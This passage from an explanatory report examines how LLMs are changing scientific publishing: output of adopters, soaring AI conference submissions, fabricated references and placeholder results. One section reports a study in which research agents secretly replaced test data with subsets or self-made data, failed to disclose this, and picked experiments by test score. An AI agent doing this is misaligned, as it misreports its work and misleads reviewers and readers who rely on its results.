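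Two of their other comparisons avoid the problem more directly. The first covers researchers whose 2023 papers identified them as adopters. Their output was 17.3 percent higher in the first half of 2024 than in the first half of 2022, or 25.1 percent higher with the stricter threshold, and the same test on data from before ChatGPT showed no rise. But this comparison has no control group, so any general growth in posting between 2022 and 2024 counts as an effect of LLMs. The second adds future adopters to the control group. They have the same dating error as the adopters, so the error cancels out. This comparison showed a rise of only about 7 percent, which is probably too low because the future adopters' own later gains reduce the estimate.

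LLM users probably increased their output by roughly 7 to 25 percent, not by a third or more. It is still unknown how much of that increase the LLMs caused. An ambitious researcher might both try new tools early and write more papers, and Kusumegi and colleagues say that none of their estimates is causal. The data end in June 2024. Current models can write code and run experiments as well as draft text, so the effect today could be much larger.

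Because more preprints do not necessarily lead to more published research, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, counted peer-reviewed articles by 107,418 social scientists from 2019 to 2025. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports their estimates that LLM adopters published 15 percent more articles in 2023 and 36 percent more in 2024. The average standing of the journals did not change significantly in 2023 and rose by about 1 percent in each of the next two years, so the extra articles did not simply go to weak journals. But the 2025 study also infers LLM use from the text, and researchers who were about to publish more anyway may have been more likely to be counted as adopters.

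*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a much larger figure, 3.02 times as many papers, for researchers who use AI in the research itself, for example to analyse data. This is weak evidence about the effect of writing with LLMs.

### Complex prose and weak papers

As a measure of quality, Kusumegi and colleagues used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They compared this with the complexity of its abstract, which they calculated by reversing the sign of a standard readability score, Flesch Reading Ease:

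complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.835

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about −43. One with 25 words per sentence and 2 syllables per word is more complex and scores higher, at about −12.

On all three servers, papers without signs of LLM use were more likely to be published if their abstracts were more complex. LLM-assisted abstracts were more complex on average, but the more complex they were, the less likely the paper was to be published. The researchers found the same reversal in the review scores of 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, and also when they counted promotional words. The reversal came mostly from longer words and much less from sentence length.

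The reversal is statistically clear but small. In the arXiv model that adjusts for field and month of posting, 20 extra points of complexity raise the odds of publication by about 4 percent for papers without LLM help and lower them by about 4 percent for papers with it. At ICLR, where scores run from 1 to 10, the same 20 points correspond to a score about 0.1 higher for papers without LLM help and 0.06 lower for papers with it. LLM-assisted papers were also not much worse overall. On arXiv, their odds of publication were about 12 percent lower than those of other papers at a complexity of −25, and only about 3 percent lower at −50.

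Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM prose "often disguises weak scientific contributions". They may be right, or authors with weak results may rely on LLMs more.

Good prose no longer helps editors judge whether a paper is good, though it isn't strong evidence that a paper is bad either. An editor with dozens of new manuscripts chooses which to send to reviewers by reading the abstracts and perhaps the introductions. Precise, fluent writing used to suggest that the authors knew their subject and had taken care, because it was hard to produce otherwise. Now anyone can have an LLM write it. *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) quotes Paul Ginsparg, a co-founder of arXiv and one of the study's authors, who told the journalist Elizabeth Gibney that slop often cannot be recognized by its abstract "or even by just skimming full text". Editors may instead give more weight to well-known names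 and universities, which would hurt the newcomers whom LLMs might otherwise help.

Reference lists look better after authors adopt LLMs. Authors cited works that were on average 0.38 years newer and slightly less famous, and they cited 11.9 percent more books, which suggests that LLMs help people find literature beyond the standard works. The finding about newer references held up when Kusumegi and colleagues compared papers by the same first and last authors, but the finding about books did not. They counted only references they could confirm as real, which excluded fabricated ones, as co-author Mathijs de Vaan explained in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026).

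### What one journal's editors saw

Unlike preprint servers, journals have records of the submissions they reject. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, an editorial in the management journal Organization Science, ran Pangram on the abstracts of all 6,957 manuscripts the journal had received since January 2021. Submissions were 42 percent higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. The editorial calls the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT was available for about half of it, so the increase from before its release may have been larger.

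The number of submissions with little or no AI text fell over this period, so manuscripts with more AI text account for more than the whole increase. This does not show that AI drove the growth, although Gartenberg and colleagues interpret it that way. Some authors who now write with an LLM would have submitted the same paper in their own words. If every author had switched to LLMs without writing any extra papers, the human-written category would also have shrunk and the others grown.

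Their evidence on incentives helps a little with this, because it suggests that LLMs lead to more submissions where universities reward the number of publications. A ranking introduced in 2005 counts business schools' publications in 24 journals, including Organization Science. The editors matched 48 schools that had responded strongly to the ranking with 48 that had not. After ChatGPT's release, yearly submissions per school rose by about 1.2 more in the first group than in the second, and almost all of the difference was in manuscripts with AI text. Without schools in mainland China and Hong Kong, the difference was about 0.8 a year and less certain.

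Since ChatGPT's release, a tenth of manuscripts have had a Pangram score above 70 percent, which marks the heaviest AI use. That is a smaller share than the editorial's tone might suggest. These manuscripts did badly with the journal's editors, who can reject a paper before review if they think it is too weak or if it breaks a rule.

| AI score of the abstract | Manuscripts | Rejected before review (%) | Invited to revise (%) |
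|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7 | 11.9 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9 | 13.1 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8 | 5.6 |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6 | 3.2 |

Manuscripts with a low AI score did as well as those with a score of zero. Those scoring above 30 percent did much worse, although the editors probably did not recognise the text as AI-written at the time. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same author, however, those with more AI text did not do significantly worse. Heavy AI use may therefore be more common among authors whose papers the journal tends to reject anyway. Editors still have to read these papers, and the journal has gone from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 senior editors to 60.

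The editors also interpret the Flesch score differently from Kusumegi and colleagues. They treat a hard-to-read abstract as badly written, and at their journal more readable manuscripts were slightly less likely to fail at the first stage. By January 2026, the average abstract was 1.28 standard deviations harder to read than five years earlier. Complex prose may never have been a sign of quality in management research, even if it was on arXiv.

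### Researchers who write in a second language

Much of the case for using LLMs in scientific writing is about fairness. Leading journals and conferences publish in English, so a biologist in Seoul has to spend time on phrasing, while a colleague in Boston can spend that time in the laboratory. If an LLM takes over that work, the biologist in Seoul should gain more from it than the colleague in Boston. Kusumegi and colleagues tested this by guessing authors' backgrounds from their names and institutions. The table shows the estimated percentage rise in output.

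| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Asian names | 43.0 | 70.9 | 70.1 |
| Asian names, at institutions in Asia | 37.7 | 89.3 | 88.9 |
| Caucasian names | 25.7 | 41.5 | 46.5 |
| Caucasian names, at institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7 | 40.0 | 46.2 |

(The main text of the article gives 43.0 percent for Asian-named authors in Asia on arXiv. In the supplement, that figure belongs to authors with East Asian names in general.)

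The pattern fits the fairness argument only roughly. Asian-named researchers in Asia should have gained more than those in the United States or Britain, who use English every day, but the difference was statistically significant only on bioRxiv. Names are also a poor guide to fluency, and the software that classified them is right about 85 percent of the time.

The dating error grows with the share of papers the detector flags, so it could also have widened the gap. If the detector flags 30 percent of one group's papers and 10 percent of another's, the formula gives apparent rises of 43 and 11 percent, even if neither group writes more than before. Authors who need help with English probably use LLMs more often, so the error could explain a good part of the difference in the table. The 2026 reply did not estimate the groups separately.

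AI text did not appear to help teams whose members all worked outside the main English-speaking countries get past editors at Organization Science. These teams were about 32 percentage points more likely to be rejected before review than other teams with similar AI scores, and more AI text raised their chance of rejection by about as much as it did for other teams. Among papers that reached reviewers, more AI text was associated with more rejections for other teams, but not for these. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI "is not leveling the playing field".

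That claim is too strong for the kind of use that matters most here. A researcher who writes a full draft and asks an LLM to correct the English will often get a low Pangram score, so the journal's data would hardly show the benefit of that help. The evidence on citations is slightly more encouraging. Drawing on earlier studies, *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* (2025) reports tentative gains in research impact for authors who use these tools, particularly those outside English-speaking countries, though the cause is still disputed.

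## Why are AI conferences receiving so many papers?

LLM users may have raised their output by up to a quarter, but submissions to AI conferences have grown much faster. ICML received nearly four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2023, and ICLR has reportedly received almost three times as many for 2027 as for 2026. LLMs cannot explain all of this growth, because submissions to NeurIPS were already growing by more than 40 percent a year before ChatGPT existed. But the latest jump at ICLR is far above the older trend, and AI probably caused a large part of it.

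### How fast submissions have grown

The table lists submissions by the year of the meeting. Authors submit months earlier, so the papers for ICLR 2027 arrived in autumn 2026.

| Conference | From | To | Average growth per year (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3,240 (2017) | 9,467 (2020) | 43 |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 17,491 (2024) | 17 |
| NeurIPS | 17,491 (2024) | 21,575 (2025) | 23 |
| ICML | 6,538 (2023) | 24,661 (2026) | 56 |
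| ICLR | 1,013 (2018) | 11,603 (2025) | 42 |
| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 68 |
| ICLR | 19,525 (2026) | 55,972 (2027, unofficial) | 187 |
| AAAI | about half as many (2025) | nearly 29,000 (2026) | about 100 |

Kim and colleagues give the ICML counts, and ICLR (2026) published its own counts for 2025 and 2026 in a fact sheet. The AAAI figures come from Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). The oldest counts come from less formal sources: Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics* for ICLR and a forum post by Joanne for NeurIPS.

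The 23 percent growth figure for NeurIPS is probably too low, because the 2025 count covers only the main track, while the 2024 count appears to include the datasets and benchmarks track as well. Adding that track's 1,995 submissions in 2025 raises the growth to about 35 percent.

NeurIPS does not seem to have published a count of papers for 2026. It reported 477 workshop proposals, "a significant increase" on the year before (NeurIPS, 2026), but people propose workshops for different reasons than they submit papers. The 2026 meeting is also spread over Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, which may have attracted more organisers.

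The ICLR 2027 figure is the least certain. It comes from a table by the AI researcher Denny Zhou, which Hiemstra (2026) posted as a screenshot on Mastodon on 8 October 2026. The table gives 55,972 submissions, which Hiemstra rounded up to 60,000. Zhou remarked that the conference had received more submissions than in all its previous years combined. ICLR does not seem to have announced a number. It wrote in its rules for authors that rapid growth "has begun to strain the review system", but that was before the papers arrived, so it does not confirm the total.

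The figure may also include papers that authors never finished, since ICLR collects abstracts before full papers. Joanne's post listed roughly 25,000 submissions for NeurIPS 2025, and the chairs later counted 21,575 valid ones. If ICLR's total fell by the same proportion, about 48,000 papers would remain, still two and a half times as many as the year before.

### How NeurIPS coped in 2025

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* reports that the main track needed 20,518 reviewers, 1,663 area chairs and 199 senior area chairs, who supervise the area chairs. To find enough area chairs, the program chairs had to take more people who nominated themselves, so more of them were doing the job for the first time. Researchers from statistical physics to psychology had also joined the field, and some new topics had few experienced reviewers.

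The chairs also relied less on bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they want to review. There was evidence of collusion rings, whose members arrange to review each other's papers, and of fake reviewer accounts. Matching papers to reviewers automatically makes collusion harder, but it gave some papers to less suitable reviewers. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end a discussion with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in private.

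Because the scores had become less reliable, the chairs focused more on disputed papers. They looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair, and sometimes rejected a paper with high scores because an area chair found a serious flaw late in the process. In 11 cases they reversed a decision because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. They accepted 5,290 papers, or 24.52 percent.

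Some authors suspected that NeurIPS had rejected good papers because it had no room for them. The chairs replied that space had played a negligible role. They said they had told senior area chairs about the venue's limits and had monitored the numbers, but had accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold.

This only partly answers the complaint. If the hall had room to spare, nobody needed to reject papers at the last minute for lack of space. But senior area chairs who had heard about the limits may have been stricter from the start. The acceptance rate was also about the same as in earlier years. If the committee was keeping to its usual rate, even unintentionally, it could have rejected a good paper in favor of a better one when the hall had room for both.

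### How many reviews the papers need

For ICLR 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, according to ICLR's retrospective. That is 3.9 reviews per submission and 4.2 per reviewer. With the same number of reviews per paper, 55,972 papers would need about 218,000 reviews. The same reviewers would have to write 12 each. At two hours a review, which is quick for a technical paper, that would take each of them about 24 hours instead of 8. To keep the load at 4.2 reviews each, ICLR would need almost 52,000 reviewers.

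ICLR had 1,634 area chairs in 2026, or one for every 12 submissions. With the same number in 2027, each would have 34 papers. Even if only 48,000 papers remained after the final deadline, each reviewer would still have more than 10.

In practice the pool of reviewers grows too, because ICLR requires many of its authors to review. But according to the fact sheet, submissions grew by 68 percent between 2025 and 2026, while the number of reviewers grew by only 18 percent, from 18,325 to 21,674. (The fact sheet's figure probably includes everyone ICLR recruited, and the retrospective's only those who delivered a review.) The number of area chairs almost doubled, so the extra work fell mainly on reviewers.

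According to Verma, AAAI's committee tripled to 28,000 members while submissions doubled, so there were fewer papers per member than the year before. However, at least two thirds of those members cannot have served on the previous year's committee, and a conference that grows this fast can keep each member's workload steady only by relying on people with less experience.

### Growth before capable LLMs

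Submissions to NeurIPS almost tripled between 2017 and 2020, when no LLM could write a usable paper. ICLR received 67 submissions in 2013, 490 in 2017 and 1,013 in 2018. In explaining the rules for 2027, ICLR's program chairs say that much of the growth in machine learning research predates AI tools good enough to play a substantive role in it.

Comparisons with other fields can help separate the effect of LLMs from the growth of AI research. Kim and colleagues compare ICML with CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction. CHI's researchers have access to the same LLMs, but its submissions only slightly more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, from 3,182 to 6,730. That is growth of 28 percent a year, compared with 56 percent at ICML. Something about machine learning itself, such as the number of people entering it, probably accounts for much of the difference. However, the comparison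 is imperfect because machine learning experiments mostly consist of code, which an LLM can write, while studies of how people use computers often need human participants.

### Jobs and reputations

ICLR's chairs attribute part of the growth to more competition for academic and industry jobs, which they write makes even many established researchers feel pressure to use AI tools to publish more. They give no figures for hiring or salaries, and nobody can tell from the conferences' data how many papers this pressure produces. Their explanation is plausible, though, because the editors of Organization Science saw a larger rise in submissions with AI text from schools that had responded strongly to a publication ranking.

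Competition and AI are hard to separate as causes. If one student uses an LLM to finish three papers instead of two, others applying for the same jobs have more reason to do the same. Both the job market and the LLM then caused the extra papers, so a calculation that assigns each a separate share would be misleading.

### Papers that come back

The same paper may appear in the totals of several conferences. Across NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and ICML 2026, 48,564 submissions were rejected or withdrawn, and many of these were revised versions of the same papers.

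A simple model shows what this does to the totals. Let N be the number of new papers in each round of submissions, a the acceptance rate, and r the share of unaccepted papers that authors submit again in the next round. Once the numbers settle down, total submissions S satisfy

S = N + r(1 − a)S

and therefore

S = N / (1 − r(1 − a)).

If conferences accept 25 percent of papers and authors resubmit 80 percent of the rest, total submissions would be 2.5 times the number of new papers, and three in five would be resubmissions. The 80 percent is only an example, because nobody seems to have measured the resubmission rate.

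Resubmission therefore makes the total much larger, but it makes the total grow from year to year only if a or r changes. ICLR's acceptance rate fell from 32 percent in 2025 to 27 percent in 2026. If r is 80 percent, a fall of that size across all conferences would eventually raise submissions by about 10 percent.

A change in r could matter more. Authors used to need days or weeks to rework a rejected paper, and some gave up. With an LLM, they can now answer the reviewers' criticisms and reformat the paper for another conference in an afternoon. If that raised r from 60 to 80 percent, with a at 25 percent, submissions would rise by 37.5 percent even if the number of new papers stayed the same. Studies that count preprints would not detect this increase, because a paper usually appears on arXiv only once however many conferences reject it.

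Overloaded reviewers may add to the problem. ICLR's chairs acknowledge that some junior researchers have a backlog of good papers that they keep resubmitting because earlier reviews were low quality. If more submissions lead to worse reviews, more good papers will be rejected and resubmitted.

### Prolific authors and paid courses

The author with more than 100 papers in the Financial Times article appears to be Kevin Zhu, who recently completed a bachelor's degree in computer science at Berkeley. His case is the best-known example of publishing in bulk. Landymore recounts The Guardian's investigation of it in *AI “Research” Papers Are Complete Slop, Experts Say*. Zhu claimed 113 papers on AI in 2025, and 89 of them were on the NeurIPS programme that December. He also runs Algoverse, which charges high school and college students $3,325 for a 12-week online course and expects them to submit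 work to AI conferences. Many of his co-authors were students on the course.

Hany Farid, who teaches at Berkeley, called the papers a "disaster" and said Zhu could not have contributed meaningfully to so many. He was "fairly convinced" that the whole operation was vibe coding, meaning people had AI tools write the software and paid little attention to how it worked. Zhu would not confirm or deny that AI had written the papers. He said his teams used "standard productivity tools", including reference managers and spellcheck, and sometimes language models for copy-editing or clarity.

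Farid's doubt about Zhu's contribution is understandable, since 113 papers a year is more than two a week. But the number doesn't show how much the students did, how good the papers are, or whether an LLM wrote them. Zhu might have added his name to many student projects without AI, just as heads of large laboratories put theirs on papers they have barely read. The course does encourage submissions from students who might never have submitted a paper, but it would have done so before ChatGPT too.

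Very prolific authors probably account for only a minority of submissions, although Landymore attributes the overwhelming volume at NeurIPS to "people like Zhu". Zhu's 89 papers were at most about 0.4 percent of the 21,575 main-track submissions, since some may have been in workshops instead. At ICLR 2026, fewer than 0.2 percent of authors submitted more than 20 papers. If ICLR had about as many authors per paper as ICML, that is at most about 120 people. With 25 papers each and no shared papers, they would account for less than a sixth of the submissions, and some of them surely lead large groups that were already publishing a lot. There may be many smaller schemes like Algoverse, but nobody seems to have counted them.

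### Papers whose authors do not review

A new paper adds to the reviewing load mainly when none of its authors can review in return. About 20 percent of ICLR 2026 submissions (roughly 3,900 papers) had no author on the conference's final list of reviewers and chairs, according to ICLR. Of these papers, about 15 percent had a single author, and about 40 percent had an author who submitted more than one such paper.

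The chairs describe these as papers with no author qualified to review, but their method would also count papers whose qualified authors did not serve that year. The group may therefore include some experienced researchers from neighbouring fields as well as beginners.

ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of these 3,900 papers, and the rest had about half the acceptance rate of papers with an author on the committee. (A quarter would be about 980, but the retrospective reports 779 desk rejections for the whole conference, so the two counts probably cover different stages.) If the overall acceptance rate was 27.4 percent, ICLR accepted perhaps 450 papers from this group. The chairs say that many of the 3,900 clearly involved low-quality or AI-generated content and that many others were excellent.

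According to the chairs, conferences across machine learning have noticed that papers with no author on the review committee are behind much of the recent rise in submissions. ICLR 2026 received 3,900 such papers, which would explain just under half of that year's increase of 7,922 submissions even if there had been none in 2025. The chairs expected the share of such papers to be much higher for 2027, when ICLR introduced caps on submissions partly for this reason.

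The overall acceptance rate also suggests that the added papers were weaker. ICLR accepted 1,653 more papers in 2026 than in 2025, equal to 21 percent of the increase in submissions. In 2025, it accepted 32 percent of all submissions. Stricter reviewing could also explain the difference.

### How much of the growth AI could explain

According to the disputed finding, authors who adopt LLMs post about a third more papers. If half of all authors adopted them and the others' output stayed the same, total output would rise by roughly 17 percent. With the more credible increase of 7 to 25 percent per user, it would rise by only about 3.5 to 12.5 percent.

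The 17 percent increase accounts for only a modest part of NeurIPS's 23 percent growth in 2025, and a still smaller part of the 35 percent that NeurIPS probably grew by. Authors take up LLMs only once. If each then writes a third more papers a year than before, total output rises to a new level and stays there. The 17 percent increase is therefore spread over the whole period in which half the authors adopted LLMs. If that took two or three years, it comes to between 5 and 8 percent a year.

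By the same estimate, AI explains even less of the growth at ICML. If AI raised submissions by 17 percent, the conference would have received about 21,100 papers in 2026 without it, instead of 24,661. AI would then account for some 3,500 of the 18,123 papers added since 2023, or about a fifth. With the lower estimates, its share would be between 5 and 15 percent.

If ICLR submissions had kept growing by 42 percent a year after 2025, the conference would have received about 16,400 papers in 2026 and 23,300 in 2027. The actual figure for 2026 was 19 percent above this trend, which existing authors' use of LLMs could just about explain. The reported figure for 2027 is 140 percent above the trend, and even the lower guess of 48,000 papers is about twice the trend. The extra output that Kusumegi and colleagues measured is too small to explain either gap.

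That estimate leaves out several ways AI could add papers. Its data are too old to cover AI agents that run experiments, which could let an author finish several papers in the time one used to take. It also doesn't account for AI making it easier to resubmit papers.

The most important omission is probably newcomers. Kusumegi and colleagues followed only established authors, so their data leave out people who submitted a first paper that they could not have written without an LLM. ICLR's chairs say that current AI systems can produce "paper-shaped objects" even for users who do not know the related work and cannot check the main claims.

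The share of papers with no reviewer among their authors would give some idea of how many newcomers there were. ICLR has not published this figure for 2027, but if it had risen from 20 percent to, for example, 50 percent, there would be about 28,000 such papers, and they would explain two thirds of the increase over 2026. Some of those authors would have submitted without AI, as newcomers must have done when ICLR doubled in size between 2017 and 2018.

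## What is wrong with the AI-generated papers?

The easiest defect to prove in an AI-generated paper is a fabricated reference, because anyone can look for the cited work. Fabricated results are harder to catch, since reviewers seldom rerun experiments. A specialist can take hours to recognise that a fluent paper makes a wrong argument or addresses a pointless question.

### References to works that do not exist

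GPTZero found the fabricated references mentioned in the Financial Times article by scanning 4,841 papers that NeurIPS had accepted in 2025. Its software looks up each reference on the web and in academic databases, and flags any that it cannot find or that only partly match a real work. An employee then checks every flag. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues published 100 confirmed cases in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They give the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53, and the higher figure is 1.1 percent of the papers scanned.

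Some of these cases are much worse than others. One paper, on measuring the uncertainty of language models, accounts for 13 of the 100, and several of its references have arXiv numbers that end in "XXXX". Another paper cites two works by "Firstname Lastname and Others". In a milder case, a paper on privacy cites a real work, which a reader could still find, but leaves out two of its authors, adds a wrong one and names the wrong conference.

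An LLM can invent a reference because it writes references as it writes any other text, by repeatedly adding a likely continuation. It has learned from the reference lists in its training data which surnames, title words and conferences tend to appear together. The likely continuation is usually correct for a famous paper, but for an obscure or nonexistent one, the model still produces something plausible without checking it against a catalogue. Models that search the web can look the reference up, which lowers the risk, but they may skip the search or copy the details wrongly.

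One entry on GPTZero's list credits DeepFM, a method for predicting what people click on, to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba at ICLR 2015. Their actual paper at ICLR that year introduced Adam, a standard method for training neural networks, and is among the most cited in the field. An LLM could easily insert such a familiar pair of names by mistake, but a person could also make this error by mixing up two entries in a bibliography file.

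GPTZero had a commercial reason to find many cases. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out that the company was using the analysis to promote its new citation checker, and Goldman reports that ICLR has hired it to check future submissions. But other researchers have since found more fabricated references at NeurIPS than GPTZero did.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) checked accepted papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and the computer security conference USENIX Security. They counted only works that do not exist and references with substantially wrong author lists, and ignored wrong years, venues and small variations in names. Even so, about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two likely fabrications, as did some award-winning papers at these conferences. Their figure comes from automatic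 checks and may include false alarms, whereas GPTZero published only cases that a person had confirmed. The share of NeurIPS papers with at least one fabricated reference is still probably well above 1.1 percent.

The best evidence of growth comes from language-processing research. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, collected all 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences of 2024 and 2025, including workshop papers. Their software took the references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv and compared each title with those in several databases, using the similarity score

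1 − d / (length of the longer title)

where d is the number of single-character changes that turn one title into the other. A reference needed a score of at least 0.9 to pass, so a 60-character title could have six wrong characters but not seven. The researchers then examined by hand all 2,950 papers with at least one failure. They confirmed a fabricated reference in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025.

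Nine in ten of the suspicious papers were therefore false alarms, mostly because software had misread the PDF or the title matching was too crude. The researchers confirmed a fabrication in 5 percent of papers with only one suspicious reference and in 61 percent of those with four.

| Papers | Source | What counted | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025, accepted | Shmatko and colleagues | At least one, confirmed by a person | 1.1 |
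| NeurIPS 2025, accepted | Russinovich and colleagues | At least two, likely | About 5 |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2024 | Sakai and colleagues | At least one, confirmed by a person | 0.28 |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP 2025 | Sakai and colleagues | At least one, confirmed by a person | 2.59 |

Esau, Shmatko and colleagues found a much higher figure in GPTZero's earlier check of papers still under review. In *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions*, they report fabricated references in 50 of 300 papers, or 17 percent. Some of these papers had an average review score of 8 out of 10. The 300 papers were probably not typical of ICLR's 19,525 submissions. If they had been, about 3,250 submissions would have had fabricated references, but ICLR desk-rejected only 779, for violations of every kind. Some authors may have withdrawn their papers first, and the conference's own check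 surely missed some cases, but these probably don't explain the whole gap.

ICLR used software to extract the references from each submission and look them up in several bibliographic databases and through a web search. The software flagged many real works, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so ICLR had area chairs review the flagged references and program chairs check all of them again. At least three people examined each flagged paper. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed fabricated reference and let the authors appeal. GPTZero's co-founder Alex Cui said the company was working with ICLR to run its tool on all 20,000 submissions, according to BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*.

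The software costs little to run. Russinovich and colleagues spent about four cents per paper in one of their scans, and at that price ICLR could have checked all its 2026 submissions for less than $800. The main burden is the time people spend reading what the software flags.

### Whether a bad reference matters

NeurIPS told Goldman that even if 1.1 percent of its papers had incorrect references because of LLMs, the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". It gave the example of an author who asks an LLM to format a reference from a partial description of a real work. This is a fair defence of the privacy paper with the wrong author list, but a much weaker one of the paper with 13 bad references, because readers cannot check the claims those sources were supposed to support.

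Authors may also include fabricated references without using an LLM themselves. Sakai and colleagues oppose automatic penalties because authors also copy references from Google Scholar and reference managers, which may already contain invented entries. GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, said that about half of the NeurIPS papers with fabricated references were probably AI-generated or showed heavy AI use. The other half apparently showed no heavy AI use, so a fabricated reference is poor evidence that an LLM wrote the rest of the paper.

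Critics think the conferences are too relaxed about invented references. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica (2026) asks whether conferences should retract papers that contain them, let the authors correct the papers, or desk-reject such papers in future. The sarcastic title implies that researchers who treat invented references as unimportant do not take their own field very seriously.

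None of these checks tested whether papers with fabricated references also have more wrong results, so both sides are guessing about the science. Until someone tests this, it seems reasonable to treat one garbled reference as an error to correct and a series of invented works as a reason to reject the paper. arXiv also penalises authors for fabricated references. Medical journals have the same problem, and there a false source could influence how doctors treat patients.

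### Results that nobody measured

Invented numbers in a table do more direct damage than an invented reference, and some authors have labelled their own numbers as invented. In *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, Nihar Shah (2026), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, searched ICLR 2027 submissions and arXiv papers for notes admitting that the results were not real. He checked the matches by hand and excluded many ambiguous ones. His list includes 20 ICLR submissions. A caption in one reads, "All values are simulated placeholder results and should be replaced by actual experimental outputs." Five of that paper's tables have notes like this.

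An arXiv paper on the list has the caption "numbers are draft placeholders for writing; replace with your real runs later". The word "your" suggests that an LLM wrote the note for its user, who then posted the paper without reading it. But a supervisor could have left the same note for a student. Shah warns that we cannot tell from such statements whether the authors ran the experiments, used AI or meant to mislead anyone.

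Only about half of the 20 ICLR submissions contain numbers that their authors describe as hypothetical, simulated or provisional. Most of the others have missing figures, blanks or entries marked "TBD" (to be determined). In two, Shah found a note explaining what "TBD" meant but no TBDs. A paper with blank tables is unfinished and wastes reviewers' time, but the blanks are not false results.

The most misleading case on the list may be an arXiv paper about proving theorems with GPT-5.5. In the abstract, the authors report success rates of up to 100 percent and say their method outperformed the alternatives. In the captions, they call the same numbers a "planning scenario, not measured results". Many researchers read only the abstract of most papers, so they would have no reason to doubt the claim.

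Twenty papers are about 0.04 percent of the reported 55,972 submissions to ICLR 2027, but Shah could find only papers that still had the note in the caption. If other authors deleted the note and kept the numbers, their tables would look normal. ICLR forbids fabricated data whether or not an LLM produced it, but a reviewer has no easy way to recognize it in such a table.

### Polished papers with hidden flaws

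The ICLR paper that reviewers suspected of being AI-generated ranked in the top 17 percent by score, according to MEXC's summary of the Financial Times article. ICLR accepted 27.4 percent of valid submissions, so a paper with that rank would normally have had a good chance of acceptance. Such papers do not usually seem to score this high, since Pangram found that average scores fell as the share of AI text rose. It is unclear from the score and the suspicion whether the work was sound or reviewers overlooked serious flaws.

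Tests of research agents show that a paper can have serious flaws that readers cannot see in its text. These agents use LLMs to propose a hypothesis, write and run the code, and write the paper. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task that the underlying LLMs could not have seen in training. In this task, a program has to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

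In one experiment, the researchers secretly reversed 20 or 30 percent of the labels in the test data. With 30 percent reversed, a program that has found the true rule will match only 70 percent of the labels, so a score clearly above that would suggest that the agent had trained on the test data or had not used the data supplied.

Neither agent trained on the test data, but both sometimes changed it. In one of its 20 runs, Agent Laboratory reported 71 percent after using only a subset of the data. In another, it generated its own data set, citing faster training or prototyping in its logs. It did not disclose the change in either paper. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or self-made data in five runs, which helped produce some scores above the ceiling, and it did not always mention this in its papers. A person who did this knowingly would be committing fraud. Luo and colleagues found no sign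 of deliberate cheating and think that the agents' internal feedback favoured shortcuts with high scores.

Both agents also tended to report whichever experiment had the best test score. To show this, the researchers gave each agent's selection mechanism five finished experiments, then reversed the order of their test scores and left the training scores alone. The mechanism favoured experiments with strong test scores even when their other results were weak. Selecting experiments this way inflates results even if no method is better than another. For example, if an agent tests 20 methods on 1,000 examples, and each method has a true accuracy of 70 percent, the best score will be nearly 73 percent on average by luck alone, assuming that the methods' errors are independent.

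The agents also had no sensible way of choosing what to test. Given a list of 20 data sets, Agent Laboratory picked the first four in 82 percent of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of how the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across five difficulty levels until the researchers told it the best previous score on each data set. The share of its choices from the easiest level then rose from 18 to 47 percent.

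A reviewer with only the finished paper would struggle to notice any of this. Luo and colleagues had an LLM judge whether such flaws were present. It was right 51 percent of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time with the agent's logs and code. They recommend that conferences require the logs and code for AI-generated research. Newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes, but reviewers still can't see how the data were chosen if the paper leaves that out.

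The problem is milder when people do their own research and leave only the writing to an LLM. The chairs of the NeurIPS Position Paper Track write that AI text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, and that reviewers have to check it. In *An analysis of AI generated content*, the chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop report that reviewers often complained about spending time on low-effort AI-generated papers.

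### Why AI authorship is a poor test of quality

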